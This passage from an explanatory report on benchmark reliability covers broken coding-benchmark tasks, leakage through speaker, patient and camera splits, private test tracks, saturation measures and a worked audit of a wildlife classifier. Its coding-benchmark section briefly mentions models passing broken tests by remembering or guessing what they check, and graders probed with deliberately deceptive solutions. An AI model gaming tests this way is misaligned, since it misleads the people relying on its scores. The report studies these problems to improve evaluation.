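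OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, again mostly because of unstated requirements and badly designed tests. The top score had already reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and in others the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

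Faulty tests distort rankings less than scores. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone, where 25 of 98 tasks had tests that depended on a name or file location the model could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the systems' ranking largely unchanged.

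### Results on fresh tasks

Progress in coding can be real despite these problems. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's leak probe found far fewer and milder cases on that benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, although practice on similar tasks may have contributed.

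Newly written tasks give cleaner evidence of what current models can do. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), working engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, and each request has its own grading program. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Before release, the team checked that every grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the team also tried alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while the weakest of the seven models scored about 32%.

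The models may have been trained on the projects' code, but the requests and solutions were new. Pigott gave partial credit and chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so 67.3% can't be compared directly with 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The study included no older models, so the results show substantial ability on unseen work but not how fast that ability has grown.

Code that passes a benchmark's tests can still fall short of what a project would accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review solutions that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions.

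## Designing a test that resists tuning

Test designers can prevent some of these failures by choosing carefully how to divide the data, who may see it, how much to tell developers about their scores, and when to replace the data. Every choice has drawbacks, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Dividing the data by speaker, patient, place or date

The usual way to make a test set is to set aside examples at random. If each person supplied several examples, most people end up in both the training and test sets. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this overlap matters for systems that try to detect depression from a voice. They cut interviews with 189 people into 6,545 short segments and used half of the segments from 38 people as the test set. They then made two training sets of 5,117 segments each, one entirely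 from the remaining 151 people and one that included 714 segments from the 38 test speakers.

A model that detects depression from speech scored 97.65% when its training data included the test speakers' voices and 58.74% when it didn't. Each person has only one diagnosis, so a model that recognises a voice from training can repeat that speaker's diagnosis. Even the lower score is worse than it looks, because 133 of the 189 people were not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 70% of them. Training the model to ignore who was speaking helped only a little, leaving a gap of 32 points.

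*Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) proposes that researchers publish two scores for every system, one from a random split and one from new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu did this for seven published designs that recognise emotions in acted speech. Across 21 combinations of design and dataset, accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 points lower on new speakers. The largest drops came from a dataset with only four speakers, where holding one out leaves very few voices to learn from. Part of the drop there therefore reflects poorer training and not an inflated random-split score. But on a dataset with 107 speakers, one design's accuracy still fell from 80.4% to 49.6%.

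Medical scans have the same problem when they produce many similar images. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces a stack of cross-sections through tissue, and neighbouring slices look almost identical. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) compared random splits of the slices with grouped splits, which kept all slices from the same patient or scan together in either the training set or the test set. On retina scans, accuracy was 89.9% with the random split and 60.3% with the grouped split. On breast tissue, an easier task, accuracy was 97.8% with the random split and 93.5% with the grouped split.

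One animal can trigger a burst of near-identical frames on a wildlife camera. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes using file names and timestamps to keep each burst in the same data split. Even so, 16% to 18% of the validation and test images shared a camera view with a training image. This overlap is acceptable if the cameras will stay where they are, but a test of performance at new locations has to hold out all the images from some cameras.

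Holding out whole hospitals often lowers a score too. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* reports that a skin cancer detector was right on 96.5% of slides from its home hospital, 92.4% from a Dutch one and 90.0% from one in Helsinki, although Helsinki supplied only 80 slides. But in *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion*, a brain-scan classifier averaged 76.5% on five held-out sites and 74.8% with a random split, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on the site.

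A split by date shows how a system ages. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, along with product reviews and scientific abstracts. Their method takes four steps:

1. Divide the timeline into periods.
2. Keep 30% of each period's examples out of training.
3. For each period $i$, train a model on everything up to the end of that period.
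4. Score every model on every period $j$, and enter the result in a grid as $M_{ij}$.

The entries with $j = i$ are ordinary test scores, and those with $j > i$ measure performance on later periods. The models that were most accurate within their own period tended to get worse fastest, so a random split can favour the wrong model. *TabReD* (2024) found a similar effect in tabular data on house prices and delivery times. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, had a smaller lead when the test data came from after the training period.

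### When a split by speaker is unreliable

Splitting by speaker works badly when there are few speakers. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, tested speech recognition in five languages with very little recorded speech. Word error rate depended heavily on which speaker they held out, but the average over all held-out speakers was close to the result of a random split. They conclude that random splits can be more reliable for such small datasets.

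This conflicts less with the depression results than it seems to, because a model can use a speaker's voice to infer a diagnosis but not to predict the speaker's next sentence. Lebryk and colleagues likewise found no sign that speech models copied more errors for speakers in their training data, but still advise benchmark builders to split data by speaker or date.

With few speakers or hospitals, a sensible compromise is to hold out each one in turn and publish all the results. This removes the temptation to report only a favourable split. *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems* (2022) found that results for detecting stutters varied enough between speaker-based splits to make such selection possible. Publishing all the results also shows how much performance varies with the group held out. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability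 of machine learning diagnostic models*, which held out each of seven Chinese hospitals in turn, the highest score was 2.8 times the lowest.

### Private tests and limited feedback

Keeping the test examples secret prevents developers from training on them. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, describe a strict version of this approach for speech recognition in 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. Entrants uploaded their models to a server, which ran them and returned only the final scores. The entrants never saw the recordings, the transcripts or their models' output, and they didn't know which accents the test covered. Kaggle's entrants, by contrast, receive the test examples without labels.

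Because the test was secret, models had to run without an internet connection in about 46 gigabytes of graphics memory, which excluded commercial systems available only online. Only three teams entered. Outsiders also cannot check a secret test for wrong labels, which is partly why Gündüz treated his result on the private Turkish recordings as a warning, not as evidence.

A private test can still leak through its scores, and the Ladder reduces this leakage by revealing less. But users usually want more detail, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In the ML-SUPERB challenge, Whisper and another model, OWSM, had almost the same character error rate on the general test (43.2% and 43.0%), but on accents and dialects Whisper's was 44.3% and OWSM's was 109.5%. The organisers therefore ranked entries on six measures, including the average error on each model's 15 worst languages.

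### The private track of the Open ASR Leaderboard

The maintainers of the Open ASR Leaderboard had to balance these aims. By March 2026 the leaderboard compared 86 models from 26 organisations, according to Srivastav and colleagues. In May the maintainers added a private track, described in Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Two companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied 11 sets of English recordings totalling about 30 hours.

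| Supplier | Read speech (hours) | Conversation (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | Australian 1.42, Canadian 1.53, Indian 1.02, American 1.45 | Indian 1.37, American 1.64 and 1.65 |
| DataoceanAI | American 2.43, British 2.43 | American 8.82, British 5.96 |

Developers submit a model together with its results on the public sets. The maintainers verify those results, run the model on the private recordings and publish five averages: overall, read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. They give no score for any single set, so that developers can't tune to one supplier or accent. Each supplier's recordings make up half of the overall average. If each supplier's sets count equally within that half, lowering the word error rate on one Appen set by four points lowers the overall average by only 0.29 points.

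This also makes the results less useful. A call centre in India can't look up the error rate for Indian conversation. Comparing accents can also mislead, because three of the five American sets are conversations, compared with two of the six others. A model with a WER of 5% on every set of read speech and 10% on every set of conversation would average 8.0% on American accents and 6.7% on the rest, even though accent had no effect on its accuracy.

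The leaderboard's default average still uses only the public sets. Users can add the private ones with a switch, and a column then shows how far each model moves in the ranking.

In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Wei Chu objected that both suppliers also sell data to companies that train speech recognisers. Appen (2026) describes itself as a leading provider of data for AI. A customer could therefore have trained on recordings much like those in the test. The maintainers had asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients. They accept that similar data could still help a model, but hope that using several suppliers will balance this out. They replied to Chu that they "completely agree" about the need for caution and had left the private sets out of the default average for that reason.

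The reply protects the main ranking from the suppliers' influence, but it leaves that ranking dependent on public recordings that anyone can tune to. It also doesn't help someone who switches to the private track. Having two suppliers roughly halves the advantage of a model trained on one supplier's data, but a developer can buy from both. Because the track doesn't score each supplier's data separately, outsiders can't see when a model does suspiciously well on one of them. Recordings from a group that sells no training data would be a better safeguard, for the same reason that Gündüz wanted an independent source in his own checks. The maintainers say that researchers can already propose datasets.

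### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

A large study seems to weaken the case for private tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are so close together near the top of the scale that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. They found that 29 were highly saturated. Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but benchmarks written by experts saturated less than others of similar age.

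Their index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

$S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose the scores are 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. The ordinary standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, so $R$ is about 4.5 and $S$ is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. The standard error is then 4.4 points and $S$ is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their ranking changed much less. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on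 this choice.

The finding about private tests is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the saturation rate from a half to a quarter, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a difference that chance could easily hide. The finding about experts is also uncertain because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. In the joint analysis, age and the number of questions were most consistently linked with saturation. Larger test sets saturated less, but the formula would partly produce that result anyway.

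Even a much larger sample couldn't show whether private tests prevent tuning, because saturation and overfitting are different. If five models score between 97.0% and 97.4%, and each would keep its score on unlimited data from the same source, the benchmark is saturated but none of the models is overfitted. If five models instead score 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and each would score five points lower on new data, the benchmark separates them well but every score is inflated. A hidden test could prevent that inflation and still saturate as models mastered the task. Faulty questions can also make scores cluster, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. A direct test would compare the same models on public and hidden examples from one source, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle competitions.

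### Renewing the test

New test examples make knowledge of the old ones much less useful. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, rotating hidden subsets, and rules set in advance for when to retire a benchmark. The main drawback is that old and new scores may not be comparable, as happened with ImageNetV2. Anyone who renews a test should therefore run several older models on both versions, to separate a change in the test's difficulty from a change in the models.

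Some organisers renew a test by collecting examples that the current best model gets wrong. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), researchers did this for 20 rounds and stopped when the models' performance on their validation sets began to level off. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) explains why progress can stall. In its model, developers train a classifier, people find its errors, and the organisers mix those errors into the data for the next round.

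Suppose developers can always get the error rate on the current data down to $\varepsilon$, but no lower. Three rounds, followed by a majority vote of the three classifiers, reduce the error on the original task to the order of $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, that is around 1%, ignoring constant factors. Further rounds may not reduce the error any more, because each old group of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture as it grows. With ten equal parts, a classifier that is 90% accurate overall could get every example in one part wrong, including those that earlier classifiers had learned to classify correctly.

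Wrong labels make this worse. When an example is mislabeled, a good classifier's correct prediction counts as an error, so people keep adding similar examples, and those with unreliable labels may come to make up a large part of the data. A layered design repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results. This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$ but takes nine rounds of collection.

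The guarantees describe the worst case, so the researchers also simulated the simpler process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On both datasets, the average error across runs levelled off above zero, although a perfect classifier existed. These results concern how much the process improves models and don't show that a test made of fresh, ordinary examples becomes less useful over time. A benchmark that adds hard cases can keep a separate set of ordinary ones to measure accuracy.

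### How many examples a test needs

To detect a fall from accuracy $p_1$ on one test set to $p_2$ on another, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent examples. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

| Fall in accuracy | Examples needed in each set |
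|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |

If the old test set is large, the new one can be smaller. With 50,000 old examples, about 2,150 new ones are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%.

Examples from the same speaker or camera are not independent, so the number has to rise by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

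where $m$ is the number of examples per speaker and $r$ is the correlation between the results on two examples from the same speaker. With 20 clips per speaker and $r = 0.1$, the factor is 2.9, and 3,800 becomes about 11,000 clips from 550 speakers. With five clips per speaker, about 5,300 clips are enough, but they must come from more than 1,000 people.

Nobody knows $r$ in advance, so the final interval should come from the data. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes the usual method. The researchers drew whole speakers at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the result. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same method to wildlife photographs by drawing whole camera sites.

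Annotators' time limits the size of most tests. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that, with unreliable annotators, the best way to rank models is to collect only one label per example. This result doesn't apply to measuring accuracy, because wrong labels change the score itself.

### An audit for a wildlife classifier

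Suppose the nature reserve from the earlier example has 60 cameras and wants to buy a classifier that names the animal in each photograph. The supplier reports 90% accuracy on its own test set, which comes from other reserves. The reserve could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the requirement before testing anything. Here it is at least 85% accuracy on the reserve's own cameras, with separate figures for infrared pictures and half-hidden animals.
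2. Ask how the supplier split its data and how many versions of the classifier it scored on the test set. If it split the photographs at random, ask for a new result with whole cameras held out.
3. Check that the test photographs are new to the classifier. A program can compare file fingerprints to find exact copies and image fingerprints to find near copies, and a person can then inspect the matches. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, such a search found 7,042 possible near copies, none of which turned out to be real. If the supplier won't share its training data, use photographs that have never left the reserve.
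4. Get about 3,800 new photographs from the supplier's original source, each from a separate animal visit, and label them by the original rules. If the old test set is at least as large, this will probably reveal a two-point fall. A clear fall suggests tuning or leaked test images, provided the new photographs aren't harder.
5. Run the classifier on 1,200 photographs from the reserve, 20 from each camera. If $r$ is 0.05, these are worth about 615 independent ones. Against an old test set of 3,800, about 430 would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Run some rival classifiers on the same photographs, including the original model if the supplier fine-tuned an existing one.
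6. Add photographs until each important condition has the equivalent of about 200 independent ones. At 85% accuracy, the interval for that condition then extends five points either way.
7. If accuracy fell in step 5 but not in step 4, look for the cause. Cover the animals and see whether the classifier still names them from the background, or move them onto backgrounds from other cameras. If the supplier can provide retrained copies, compare those too.
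8. Keep the reserve's photographs private and tell the supplier only whether each new version passed. Replace the photographs every year, and run the old version of the classifier on both sets.

The first three steps take little work and may end the audit early. Step 4 takes the most work, since labelling 3,800 photographs at 15 seconds each takes about 16 hours, and the supplier may not cooperate. A reserve that only wants to know whether the classifier works on its own cameras can skip step 4. But if it then gets a low score in step 5, it won't know whether the supplier's figure was inflated or its own photographs are harder to classify.

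For a speech recogniser, speakers take the place of cameras, and the conditions might be accents, telephone calls and background noise. The sample sizes don't carry over directly, because errors on neighbouring words are correlated. The tester should transcribe a first batch from perhaps 50 speakers, resample whole speakers to estimate the confidence interval, and recruit more if it is too wide.
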